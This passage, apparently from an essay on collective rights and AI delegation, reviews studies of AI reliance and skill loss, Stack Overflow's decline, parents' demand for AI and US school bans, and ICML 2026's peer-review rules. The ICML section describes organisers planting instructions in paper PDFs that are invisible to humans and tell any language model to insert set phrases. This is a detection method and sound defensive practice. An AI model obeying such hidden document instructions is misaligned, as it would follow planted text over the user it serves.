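*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that individuals lose something when they rely on AI. In its first experiment, people recruited online got fifteen fraction problems. For the first twelve, a randomly chosen group had a chatbot that had been given the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and compared the two groups on the last three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

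That experiment's rule for excluding participants was flawed. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could easily solve that many. The rule and an attention check together removed 43 of 163 people from the group without AI but only 6 of 191 from the group with it. The second experiment instead excluded people based on a short test taken before anyone had AI help, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

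| | With AI help earlier | Without AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: problems solved unaided | 57% | 74% |
| Experiment 1: problems skipped | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2: problems solved unaided | 71% | 77% |
| Experiment 2: problems skipped | 10% | 7% |

The difference in skipped problems in the second experiment could easily be due to chance. In that experiment, 61 percent of the people with a chatbot said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they later solved 65 percent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who had no AI. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so other differences between them may explain the gap. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people also did worse after AI help. All the sessions lasted about 15 minutes, too short to show whether the effect lasts or builds up.

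Other studies had mixed results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, against 3.86 for people who had not asked. Participants again chose whether to ask, so the help itself may not explain the difference. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomized experiment, found no sign that AI use harmed later unaided performance, and less-educated participants improved slightly. Its follow-up questions were about the task participants had just done with AI, whereas Liu and colleagues set new problems. People may remember an answer that AI gave them without being able to solve a new problem.

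The most worrying result for a profession comes from colonoscopy, an examination in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that doctors at several centres found such growths in 28.4 percent of unassisted examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of unassisted examinations afterwards. The study could not separate the effect of AI from other changes that may have happened over the same period.

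### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public, is the best place to look for a loss across a whole group. Kallel and El Louadi report that del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) found that activity fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, compared with similar sites and with regions where people had limited access to ChatGPT. Those comparisons make a general decline in online forums an unlikely explanation. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) adds that the fall was largest for the most popular programming languages, and that newer users left while experienced ones stayed.

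*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined which kinds of question disappeared. For the study, an AI system rated the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7 percent three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 53.8 percent. The code in the questions also became more complex.

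These figures are shares, so they don't show that people asked more advanced questions. If the total number of questions fell by more than about 72 percent, so did the number of advanced ones. Han and colleagues also conclude that the loss of easy questions was concentrated in topics with plenty of existing material, where AI does best, but the evidence for this is thin. The weekly decline in the share of basic questions sped up by 0.13 percentage points on common topics and 0.11 on rare ones, and the rare topics have so few questions that the second figure could be due to chance.

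*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) tracks groups of users on a question-and-answer site from a year before ChatGPT's release to a year after. People who had mostly asked questions asked fewer and began to post more answers. Their answers became more similar to ChatGPT's, and other users accepted them less often. People who had mostly answered questions posted fewer answers, though other users accepted a larger share of them. So the site received fewer answers from its most reliable contributors and more from people whose answers were less useful.

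The figures show that programmers contribute less to a shared archive, but not that they collectively know less or can solve fewer problems. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company documents. That move could still do harm, because an answer in a private chat helps the person who asked, while an answer on Stack Overflow helps anyone who searches for it later. But if chatbots give later users the same help, the archive matters less. Nobody has yet measured whether a field becomes worse at solving its problems when it stops discussing them in public.

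### Who would owe what to whom

General knowledge is a public good in which no single person has a large stake, so it meets Raz's conditions for a collective right fairly well. The group is harder to identify. The programmers who use Stack Overflow are one candidate, and they are loosely organised. The site banned AI-written posts soon after ChatGPT appeared, but it can't stop its members from asking a chatbot instead. The wider group of people who use AI answers has no organisation.

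If each programmer had a duty to keep thinking for herself, she could obey it by fixing every bug unaided and telling nobody, which would add nothing to the public archive. In the knowledge-collapse model, effort adds to general knowledge automatically, but on Stack Overflow somebody has to write the solution down. An effective duty would therefore have to require people to publish, which demands much more of them. Nobody could check whether she had thought before asking an AI without reading her private conversations.

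The duty would also apply to many people whose contribution hardly matters. Of the 926,739 people who posted on Stack Overflow in the year before ChatGPT, Kim and colleagues classed only 2.2 percent, or about 20,000, as mainly answering questions. In the knowledge-collapse model, each person's contribution is infinitely small, so no single user could make the significant difference that Raz requires. And if the benefit goes mostly to later generations, today's users would not owe the duty to one another.

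A duty on AI providers avoids most of these problems. There are few providers, each affects millions of people, and a regulator can inspect what they do. They are also outside the group, so the objections to member duties don't apply. The duty could require them to label AI-generated text, as Baumann and colleagues propose, or to offer hints as well as answers. But a cap on accuracy would restrict the group's members as much as a rule addressed to them, because sick people would be harmed by worse medical advice even though the legal duty fell on the provider.

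A subsidy for public knowledge leaves people free to use AI. Governments can pay for open archives and for people to check and maintain them, and one country can start without waiting for others. The weakness is that if programmers take their problems to chatbots, the people paid to answer questions will have little to work on. Governments may therefore also have to pay people to write up problems they have already solved. The case for the subsidy is ordinary economics and doesn't need a right, although a right could give the public a claim on the government to provide it, like the pedestrians' claim on their city.

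Duties on members are easiest to defend in licensed professions. A medical board can require a certain amount of unaided practice. That requirement is limited and can be checked, and patients would benefit during the doctors' own careers. Acemoglu and colleagues' result about elasticity suggests that such a minimum could also make collapse less likely. Programmers, as Han and colleagues note, have no licensing system, so nobody can make the same rule for them.

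## Parents' demand for AI tools and school bans on AI

Unlike programmers, schoolchildren have parents and school authorities who can limit their use of AI. When a teenager has a chatbot do her homework, her marks may improve while she learns less, and other parents may feel that their children need one too. Economists have measured this pressure on parents. In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted pupils' use of AI.

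### What parents would pay

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, ran their two main experiments on 1,992 parents of children aged 13 to 18, recruited online. They asked each parent the most they would pay for a three-month subscription to the chatbot plan Claude Pro, worth $60, for their teenager's schoolwork. Each parent answered four times, assuming in turn that 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of other teenagers in their state used AI.

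People often misstate what something is worth to them, so the researchers gave parents a financial reason to answer honestly. They told parents that one in every hundred would win either the subscription or a random sum of money. A winner got the subscription if the value she had stated was higher than the sum, and the money otherwise. Suppose the subscription is worth $25 to her. If she says $40 and the sum is $30, she gets the subscription but would have preferred the money. If she says $10 and the sum is $20, she gets the money but would have preferred the subscription. She is sure to get the one she values more only if she says $25. About half of the parents failed a test question about this procedure and could not continue, so the results cover only parents who understood it.

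The prize depended on the parent's answer for the scenario closest to actual AI use in their state. The working-paper version, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues' *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), reports that use was above 70 percent in every region in the sample except South Dakota, so the prize almost always depended on their answer for the 80 percent scenario. Parents didn't know this, and they rated all four scenarios as fairly likely.

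In the first experiment, parents would pay $1.83 more for every 10-percentage-point increase in other teenagers' use of AI. They would pay about $11 more, an increase of over 60 percent, if 80 percent of teenagers used AI than if 20 percent did. People who answer four versions of a question in a row may exaggerate the differences between them, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which each of 186 parents saw only one scenario. Parents offered an average of $17.98 if 20 percent of teenagers used AI and $26.02 if 80 percent did. Even the higher figure is less than half the price of the subscription. Most families could already use a free version, so these amounts show what parents would pay for a better tool, not the total value they place on AI.

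### A warning that changed opinions more than demand

All the parents in the first experiment read that AI improves people's writing while they use it. A random half also read that high school students who had used AI for a semester scored nearly 20 percent lower on a test taken without it. This warning came from a 2025 field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 students in Turkey, which found a 17 percent drop.

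On average, parents who read the warning went from thinking that AI improves students' skills to thinking that it harms them. But they would pay only 36 cents less for the subscription, a difference easily explained by chance. The warning did raise the share of parents who would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI and that all learn as they did before it existed, from 44 percent without it to 57 percent with it.

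Parents' demand for AI depends partly on what they read about it. In the second experiment, where parents did not read about AI's benefits, the warning lowered what they would pay by $4.22, or almost a fifth, and made them about a third less responsive to other teenagers' use of AI. In a later experiment, a stronger warning that summarised a policy report on the risks of AI in education also lowered demand. In every version, though, parents still offered more when more teenagers used AI, so the warnings did not remove the pressure from other families.

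### The rat race

Bursztyn and colleagues explain the results with a model of a rat race, in which a parent buys AI for her child but would rather it did not exist. Four things matter to her besides the price, *p*. One is the short-run gain, *G*, that her child gets from using AI, mainly in marks. Another is *L*, the skill that the child loses in the long run. *F* is how far a child without AI falls behind because other children use it. Finally, *S* is what her child loses later because everybody else's skills have declined as well. She is in a rat race when

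p + L ≤ G ≤ p + L + F + S

Suppose the price is $20, and she values *L* at $30, *F* at $25 and *S* at $15. The two limits are $50 and $90. If AI's short-run gain is worth $40 to her, she doesn't buy it. At $60, she buys it but would prefer a ban. At $100, she buys it and is glad it exists. A warning about lost skills raises *L*, which should make her want a ban more and buy less. In the model, demand can still stay the same because the warning also suggests that other children will lose skills, which makes each child's own loss matter less.

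*F* and *S* are different kinds of harm. *F* comes from competition over rank, where one child's better place pushes another child down. *S* is the loss of a shared benefit, that of growing up and working among people who can think for themselves. The experiments give good evidence of *F* but no evidence either way about *S*, because the researchers varied how many teenagers used AI but not how much of their ability to think for themselves those teenagers had lost.

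The number of families in the race is also uncertain. In the first experiment, 458 of the 993 parents said that they would prefer no student to use AI but had a teenager who used it at least occasionally. When the researchers asked why, 92 of them, about a fifth, cited social pressure, the most common kind of reason. Bursztyn and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, since people often leave reasons out of short answers. But the 92 include parents who said that AI is so common that teenagers should know how to use it, which can be a good reason without any race. Other parents said they couldn't control what their child did. If 92 is a rough minimum and 458 a maximum, between 9 and 46 percent of the 993 parents were in a rat race.

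The researchers compare the race to a prisoner's dilemma because they assume in their model that AI gives a child an advantage whatever other children do. Some of their evidence points to an assurance problem instead. In a third experiment, with 200 parents, most said they would not let their child use AI if nobody else in the class did. No money depended on that answer, and parents in the main experiments still offered a fair amount of money when only 20 percent of teenagers used AI. Still, if even half of those who gave that answer meant it, an agreement among the families in a class could achieve much of what a ban would.

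### Do parents learn from one another?

A more innocent explanation for why demand rises with use is that parents may take other families' choices as a sign that AI is good, just as a full restaurant suggests good food. Better information would then be the right remedy, and a ban would be unnecessary. If parents were learning this way, those who heard that AI was popular should think better of it and be less keen to ban it.

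In the third experiment, half of the parents imagined that 20 percent of teenagers used AI and the other half imagined that 80 percent did. Support for a ban differed by only 2 percentage points, but with 200 parents the experiment could have missed a 10-point difference. In the fourth experiment, the researchers told 674 parents that, in an earlier survey, either 40 or 80 percent of teenagers in their state had used AI. Parents who heard the higher figure estimated local use to be 15 percentage points higher. But they rated Claude Pro only 0.18 points higher on a ten-point scale, and their support for a ban was 3 percentage points lower. Both differences could be due to chance. They also didn't consider AI skills more important or reasoning less important for their child's future.

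Given these tests, learning from peers is unlikely to be the main cause. The tests don't rule out a small role, because the researchers didn't measure again how much these parents would pay.

### The parents who did not want a ban

The conclusion of the argument against delegation, that the group ends up in a state no member wanted, is too strong for these parents. Without the warning, 56 percent did not prefer a world in which no student uses AI, and even with it, 43 percent did not. Many families regret the race they are in, but many others at the same schools would rather keep AI.

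A vote like those Alaska Native shareholders can hold would therefore have failed among the parents who hadn't read the warning and passed among those who had. The warning was accurate but narrow, because the Turkish experiment also tested a chatbot that guided students through problems instead of solving them, and that version did little or no harm to their later results. Similarly, when Bursztyn and colleagues asked 202 parents about two products for schoolwork, 56 percent supported banning a program that solves maths problems, but only 39 percent supported banning a tutoring program. Parents would pay more for either product if other families had it.

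The yes-or-no question also doesn't show what the 43 percent wanted, and some of them may favour limits short of a ban. Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (2026), an analysis of a national survey, found that 57.6 percent of parents of middle and high school students wanted material on responsible AI use in all classes.

*When product markets become collective traps* (2025), an earlier study by three of the same researchers and Benjamin Handel, found a similar conflict over social media. Many college students would pay to have everyone, including themselves, give up a platform, although they would not have given it up alone. This is stronger evidence of a trap in one respect, because the students put a price on the removal, while the parents only said whether they preferred it. If every student gave up AI, none would fall behind for not using it, just as nobody misses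 out on a social network that everyone has left, but each student would also lose whatever real help AI gave.

### The rules in New York and Los Angeles

On September 2, 2026, New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced a one-year ban on using generative AI at school for pupils from preschool through eighth grade, when most are 13. The same day, Los Angeles administrators revealed that they had blocked it for pupils of every age. Both districts had blocked ChatGPT soon after its release and reversed those decisions within a year (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

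Parents strongly influenced New York's decision. In March, Samuels issued guidance that left most student use of AI to teachers' judgment. *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026) reports that thousands of parents then petitioned for a moratorium. According to *No AI until high school* (Taitt), more than half of the City Council signed a letter against expanding AI in classrooms. Samuels admitted that the guidance had "missed the mark".

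*LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that senior administrators in Los Angeles imposed the moratorium on their own authority. The elected school board had voted in June to limit screen time but had not made a rule on AI. Board members learned of the moratorium at a committee meeting, as did parents who had come to demand one. One board member, Nick Melvoin, didn't object to the policy but was uncomfortable that it had not come from the board.

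| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The mayor and the schools chancellor | Senior administrators, without a board vote |
| Who loses access | Nearly 600,000 pupils, through eighth grade | About 378,000 pupils, in all grades |
| High school students | Two lessons a year about AI, and five trial programs for at most 50,000 students | No access, although students of 13 and over could use approved tools until this year |
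| Teachers | May use AI to plan lessons but not to grade | May use AI on district devices |
| Next step | An advisory group reports in April 2027 | A committee reports to the board by the end of the school year |

New York makes exceptions for pupils with disabilities, pupils learning English and high school career courses such as computer science. *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) gives the example of eye-tracking software that lets severely disabled students type. The city is also dropping more than 38 products or switching off their AI features. When reporters asked how he would enforce the policy, Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to follow it, and he named no penalty.

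Los Angeles schools enforce their ban on AI with a web filter. Dale (2026), in *LAUSD students barred from AI use in a surprise to school board*, explains that the filter blocks anything it classes as an AI tool on the district's laptops and tablets. It also works on a student's own computer, but only while she is signed in to her school account. If she signs out, the district cannot stop her from using AI.

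Neither rule covers the AI use that the parents in the experiments were offering to pay for. Campos and Singleton (2026) surveyed American school principals and found that students mainly use AI for homework help and writing. When a reporter asked about cheating at home, Samuels said the city would keep supporting teachers and talking to parents. A student who writes her essay at home with a paid chatbot still competes with one who doesn't. The Los Angeles filter probably most affects students whose only computer belongs to the school. Quebec's language law had a similar gap, since families who could afford an unsubsidised English school were free to use one.

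Schools can affect homework without watching it, because they decide what counts towards a grade. In the rat race example, a parent bought AI because its short-run gain was worth $60 to her, and she would buy only if it was worth at least $50. If teachers graded only work that students did in class, the gain might fall to $40, and she would stop buying. Class time is scarce, though, so students would get less practice at long pieces of writing. But the policy would deter families who are in the race without affecting those who want AI for its own sake.

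### What AI does to learning

Mamdani defended New York's policy partly by saying that he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students, apart from ones that AI companies paid for. There is some evidence that AI benefits older students.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, studied 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use AI, and about two-thirds of that group did. All the students then took a five-question test without AI. The group with access scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the other group's 56.3 percent, a gain of 0.27 standard deviations, or about a third of a question. A week later, again without AI, the group with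 access was still 5.1 points ahead.

Students who mainly asked the chatbot to explain things kept their gains and tended to write better essays a week later. Those who had it write for them produced better essays at first, but the improvement disappeared once they had to write unaided. Students chose how to use the chatbot, so other differences between them may explain part of this. The gains also tended to be larger among stronger students, so free access could widen the gaps in a class.

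Although the Turkish experiment found harm over a semester and Contractor and Reyes found a benefit over a week, both indicate that students learn when AI explains and learn less when it replaces their own work. The Turkish chatbot that only guided students improved their results while they had it and did little lasting harm. Contractor and Reyes note that studies of learning at work have mixed results. AI helped customer-support agents learn, but software engineers who learned a new programming library with an AI assistant did substantially worse on a later test without it. Bursztyn and colleagues describe the evidence on AI's long-run effects on learning as still emerging and debated.

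This evidence fits New York's policy better than Los Angeles's. New York restricts AI most at the ages where good studies are scarcest, and it chose trial programs for high schools partly because students do their own thinking in them. The Los Angeles filter blocks both programs that explain algebra and programs that hand over the answers, even for 17-year-olds. Los Angeles can defend the block as a pause while its committee works. If the block lasts for years, older students may lose real help at school, while those with a computer at home can keep using either kind of program.

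### Whose right the bans would enforce

A defender of collective rights could find some support in the experiments. In a state with 1,000 teenagers, one more AI user raises the share of users by a tenth of a percentage point, and each other parent would then be willing to pay about 2 cents more for the subscription. No parent could demand that another family give up AI because of 2 cents, but across the other 999 families the total is about $18. This is the pattern that Raz's third condition describes. However, the $18 measures pressure, not harm, and nobody has compared the harm with what the one family gains.

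Raz also requires the right to be a right to a public good. A school where children can do their own work without falling behind is one, since every pupil benefits and none uses the benefit up. Parents who want a ban could claim a joint right to such a school, but not to a high place in the class, because only a few students can have that.

The two districts have not defended their rules in this way. Mamdani and Samuels argued that each child needs to struggle with hard problems herself, and Mamdani compared AI to a stove that a six-year-old is too young to use. That reason would apply equally in a school with one pupil. It is paternalistic, but paternalism is much easier to defend for children than for the adult professionals whom other rules against delegation would bind. If it rests on a right, that right is each child's own right to a proper education, which the school has a duty to provide.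 Much of New York's policy imposes duties of this kind on schools and on the companies that sell them software.

Most of the features that would distinguish a collective right from an ordinary rule are also missing. A New York parent can't exempt her own child from the moratorium, but the city's parents can't waive it as a group by voting to end it either. The mayor can extend or change it after a year, depending on the results. Mills Rodrigo reports that a coalition of New York teachers, parents and students that campaigned for the moratorium wants a more democratic process for the lasting policy. With its one-year limit, the moratorium seems more like a trial than a right, which is supposed to resist small trade-offs.

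Individual rights, by contrast, do shape New York City's policy on AI in schools. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* states that schools must by law provide the technology in a disabled student's education plan, regardless of the city's rules on AI. Parents with concerns about an AI tool in class can go to the principal or a local education council. They have nobody to complain to about a neighbour's AI subscription, even though, when children compete, the neighbour's child's use of AI puts theirs at a disadvantage.

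The bans are ordinary rules and coordinate families only during school hours. A rule that ended the race would have to cover homework, and would bind the 43 percent of parents who don't want a ban even after reading about the risks. Calling it a right of all parents would not make those parents agree to it. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that families agree to opt out together. Such agreements could cover homework and would bind only those who consented. Any family that didn't join would keep its advantage, so an agreement is most likely to last in a class where nearly all the parents want to hold back and are only waiting for the others.

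## A scientific conference's rule against AI in peer review

Families who agree to keep their children off AI can do little about a family that breaks the agreement, but machine-learning researchers had more power over one another. In 2026, thousands of them agreed to review papers for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) without using AI. When some reviewers broke that agreement, the organisers rejected hundreds of papers.

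### Authors who must review

Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, other researchers in the field check it for errors and recommend accepting or rejecting it. A field relies on this process, called peer review, to catch mistakes. In computer science, the leading conferences publish full papers and can carry as much weight as journals. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that the conference ICML received 24,661 submissions for 2026, almost four times as many as in 2023, and accepted 26.6 percent of them. Main-track papers got just under four reviews each on average.

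To find enough reviewers, ICML makes authors review, a system called reciprocal reviewing. Each submission must name one qualified author to review other papers, and the same person can be named on at most two submissions. Anyone with four or more submissions must also review. A paper is exempt if, for example, none of its authors is qualified. ICML aimed to give each reviewer five or six papers and did not allow reduced loads.

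Everyone who reads the literature benefits from careful reviews, including people who never write one, so researchers have a reason to leave the work to others. Reciprocal reviewing ties the duty to review to something they want for themselves, because ICML can refuse to publish authors who don't do their share.

The rule's weak point is that the conference can require a review more easily than it can require a person to have judged the paper. A reviewer who passes the job to a chatbot saves hours, but a poor review hurts the authors. *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, a blog post by a researcher who won a top reviewer award that year, describes a review of the researcher's own paper that listed more than twenty weaknesses, several of them factually wrong. The researcher suspects, without proof, that AI wrote much of it. A careless reviewer can add a plausible objection with almost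 no effort, but the authors may need a paragraph to answer it.

Delegation can also make the review process worse as a whole, even when the AI is better than the reviewer. Suppose a person has a 40 percent chance of spotting a serious flaw and an AI system has a 60 percent chance. Four people working separately all miss the flaw 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). If one of them submits the AI's opinion instead of her own, the miss rate falls to 9 percent. If two do, it rises to 14 percent, since the AI gives both the same answer. If all four do, it rises to 40 percent, because the paper now gets one independent opinion instead of four, even though the AI is a better judge than any of the reviewers.

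The result depends on how good human reviewers are. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews noticed a planted flaw, while GPT-4 could find certain flaws. If people usually do that badly, four copies of the AI's review would catch more errors than four people. A conference can also run the AI itself and get its help without losing any human readers. In the made-up example, four people plus one AI miss the flaw only 5 percent of the time. Another conference, AAAI, added AI-written reviews to the human ones in 2026, and 53.9 percent of the ICML participants whom Kim and colleagues surveyed supported some kind of trial.

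### Two policies

ICML banned reviewers from using language models in 2025. That November, the organisers of the next conference surveyed past reviewers about its policy. They first offered a choice between two policies that both allowed some use, and several of the 150 people who replied asked why a complete ban was not an option. A second survey, sent to 500 people, included a ban and received 74 replies. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40 percent strongly preferred to review under the ban and about 30 percent under the more permissive policy. About half would have required the ban for reviews of their own papers. About 40 percent said that losing AI help with writing would hamper them, and some might have stopped reviewing. The organisers concluded that any single rule would alienate many people, so they adopted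 two.

Under ICML's Policy A, reviewers could not use language models at any stage, except by accident in tools such as search engines and spell checkers. Policy B let reviewers use the models to understand a paper, explore related work and polish a review they had written, as long as the service did not train on the paper. They could not ask a model to assess a paper's quality, list its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for its authors or write the review. Policy B therefore let reviewers use AI to help them read and write, but not to judge the paper for them.

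Authors either required Policy A for their paper or allowed Policy B. Reviewers said which policy they preferred or that they would accept either. A paper that required A went only to reviewers working under A, while a paper that allowed B could go to reviewers working under either policy. Anyone who wanted their own paper reviewed without AI also had to be willing to review without it.

| | Required or preferred A | Allowed or preferred B | Accepted either |
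|---|---|---|---|
| Main-track papers | 29.4% | 70.6% | (same as allowing B) |
| Reviewers | 16.2% | 33.9% | 49.9% |

Far fewer authors required the ban than the survey had suggested. The survey was small, and its respondents were answering a hypothetical question and did not have to commit to reviewing without AI. Even so, about 63 percent of reviewers worked under Policy A, because the organisers assigned it to most of those who would accept either policy. The organisers say they never assigned Policy A to anyone who strongly preferred B.

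### The rejections

To find violations, the organisers put an instruction in each paper's PDF, invisible to human readers, that told any language model to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. They announced the results in March 2026. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that the phrases appeared in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers working under Policy A, about 1 percent of all reviews. A person checked each case, since a reviewer might only have mentioned the hidden text. The organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000.

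The organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions, because the reciprocal reviewer named on each had broken the policy. There were 398 of these reviewers. The first version of the announcement said 506, but the organisers corrected it on March 26, explaining that the other 108 flagged reviewers were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission. Since one person could be the named reviewer on at most two papers, 99 people must have been named on two rejected papers and 299 on one.

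The organisers also deleted the flagged reviews. If more than half of a reviewer's reviews contained the phrases, they deleted all of that person's reviews and removed the reviewer. They removed 51 people this way. Area chairs, the researchers who oversee a group of papers and recommend decisions, then had to find replacements. Mao (2026), in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, describes handling 16 papers that year, more than at any earlier conference, and already struggling to fit in the work. One of the 16 was rejected under the rule.

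The hidden phrases mainly caught reviewers who uploaded a paper to an AI and copied its answer. A reviewer could avoid detection by rewriting the text, and the method was publicly known for most of the review period. In July, more than two months after authors learned the decisions, Kim and colleagues surveyed participants anonymously. They also ran samples of reviews through Pangram, a program that classifies text as written by a person or by AI.

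| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing the hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviewers who admitted a use their policy prohibited | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Reviews classed as human-written, among reviewers assigned at random | 48.2% | 35.4% |

If the survey is representative, nearly five reviewers broke Policy A undetected for each one the organisers caught. But the people who answered were a small, unusually committed group, and the survey left out reviewers already found to have broken the policy. Pangram's results suggest that the true figure is higher, though the tool can misclassify text. The table also shows that the ban made a difference, since reviewers randomly assigned to Policy A wrote noticeably more reviews without AI than those assigned to B.

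### Temptation or disagreement

People who break a rule they have accepted have more likely given in to temptation than rejected the rule. No reviewer under Policy A had strongly asked for Policy B, and each had to affirm on the ICML review form that they had followed their policy and understood the penalty. Survey respondents who said some of their AI use had been inappropriate or in a grey area commonly cited having too many papers and too little time. That fits the prisoner's dilemma, since an overworked reviewer gains by delegating whatever others do but still wants careful people to review her own paper.

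Disagreement probably played some part, however. Half of all reviewers had said they would accept either policy, so many of them only tolerated the ban. Pangram classed 59 percent of reviews as human-written among people who had asked for Policy A, compared with 47 percent among those who had accepted either policy and been assigned A. Policy A also banned uses that looked harmless, such as correcting the English in a finished review, and some reviewers may have thought that breaking this part of the rule wronged nobody. Others were unsure what was allowed, mostly under Policy B. By July, nearly a tenth of the reviewers who answered could not say which policy they had been under.

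Mutual trust might not have been enough either. Authors who required Policy A knew that everyone reviewing their papers had agreed to the ban, which is about as much assurance as a conference can give. But some reviewers may have cheated because they assumed others were cheating, and the survey did not ask about that.

### Little difference to the decisions

As an experiment, the organisers had taken 16,877 papers whose authors allowed Policy B and randomly assigned a tenth of them to reviewers who were all under Policy A. Kim and colleagues compared this tenth with the rest.

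| | Moved to Policy A | Left under Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average length of a review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The differences in acceptance and scores could easily be due to chance. Area chairs rated the second group's reviews slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but about half of that gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for review length. In an earlier experiment at another conference, people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding anything useful. A second comparison, of 940 papers with reviews from people randomly assigned to each policy, found no difference in scores or rated quality.

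This is evidence against the complete ban, at least if the ban is meant to produce better decisions. It is weaker evidence about delegating judgment, because both policies prohibited that. It also covers only one year. A field that stopped reviewing for itself would lose the ability slowly, as fewer young researchers learned to find the weak point in an argument, and a comparison of decisions made within three months could not detect that loss.

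Some people wanted the ban for reasons unrelated to the decisions. Among reviewers who had not used a language model, 11.8 percent said that reviewing is a human activity whatever machines can do, or that they owed authors a person's attention. This view can support a promise between people who share it, but it meets Raz's first condition only if authors are better off in some way because a person read their work.

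### Co-authors who did nothing wrong

Most papers in the field have several authors, and a rejection affects all of them. The co-authors could choose whom to name as the reviewer, but they couldn't check what that person did. ICML's rules required reviewers to keep papers confidential, and only the reviewer could see which policy applied to her. A doctoral student might have had a paper rejected because a senior colleague pasted somebody else's work into a chatbot.

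*ICML's Peer-review Ethics* allows the organisers to reject every paper on which a negligent reviewer is an author, but they rejected only those that had named the person as their reviewer. This makes the penalty easier to defend, because a submission must supply a reviewer in return for being reviewed, and these had in effect supplied none. Still, the organisers could have let the co-authors write the missing reviews themselves. That would have spared innocent people and helped the area chairs, but it would also have made the penalty a much weaker deterrent.

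Other critics thought the penalty would backfire. One researcher, quoted in Briefly's *Major conference catches illicit AI use*, said the penalty would "only demotivate all the reviewers" and lead them to avoid policies that ban AI. If that happens, papers that require human reviewers will struggle to find them. Authors who want a ban must also be willing to review under it, which gives some protection against a shortage. But that protection fails if authors stop asking for the ban because they fear the penalty.

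### ICLR's rules on disclosure

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine-learning conference, mostly let reviewers choose their tools but held them responsible for their reviews. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model, keep papers confidential and take responsibility for any errors the model introduced. After complaints about poor AI-written reviews in November 2025, ICLR said it would use detection software only to decide which reviews people should examine. Reviewers would face penalties for false claims or invented references, whether or not AI had produced them.

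This avoids punishing a careful reviewer for using AI to tidy her prose, and the evidence is in the review itself. But it can't protect independent judgment, because a reviewer who adopts an accurate AI opinion has made no false claim. Naddaf reported in *Nature* that Pangram's makers judged about 21 percent of the 75,800 reviews to be entirely AI-generated. That figure suggests how much delegation a disclosure rule may leave in place, though it isn't a rate of rule-breaking, since ICLR hadn't banned such reviews outright.

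For 2027, ICLR also requires reviewers to first file an unpolished report written without AI, which senior organisers can compare with the final review. A substantial mismatch counts as misrepresentation and can lead ICLR to reject all of the reviewer's papers. The early report gives ICLR some evidence that the reviewer formed a view, so requiring it comes closer to protecting judgment than banning a tool does. A reviewer could still cheat by reading an AI's opinion and typing it out as rough notes.

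### Promises, rights and publication

Authors who required Policy A plausibly had a right to a review without AI, but it was an individual right. The conference had promised them such a review, and in return any of them who reviewed had to accept the same terms. Each author also had a lot at stake, because one bad review out of four can get a paper rejected. Her interest in a fair reading of her own paper may well justify the duty by itself, in which case Raz's third condition isn't met.

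Authors could also give up the protection for their own paper without asking anyone else, and they did so for 70.6 percent of papers. This is the opposite of group waiver, which stops an Alaska Native shareholder from releasing her own shares. Letting authors decide makes sense because they bear most of the consequences of how reviewers treat their paper.

The ban on delegating judgment is a better candidate for a collective right. It applied under both policies, so even authors who would have welcomed an AI's verdict couldn't waive it. It also protects people who rely on published papers but have only a tiny stake in any one review. But the members couldn't lift the ban as a group. The organisers wrote it after hearing from 224 past reviewers, and next year's organisers can change it. Members might well have voted to keep it, since survey respondents were much less supportive of using AI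 to judge a paper than to polish a review.

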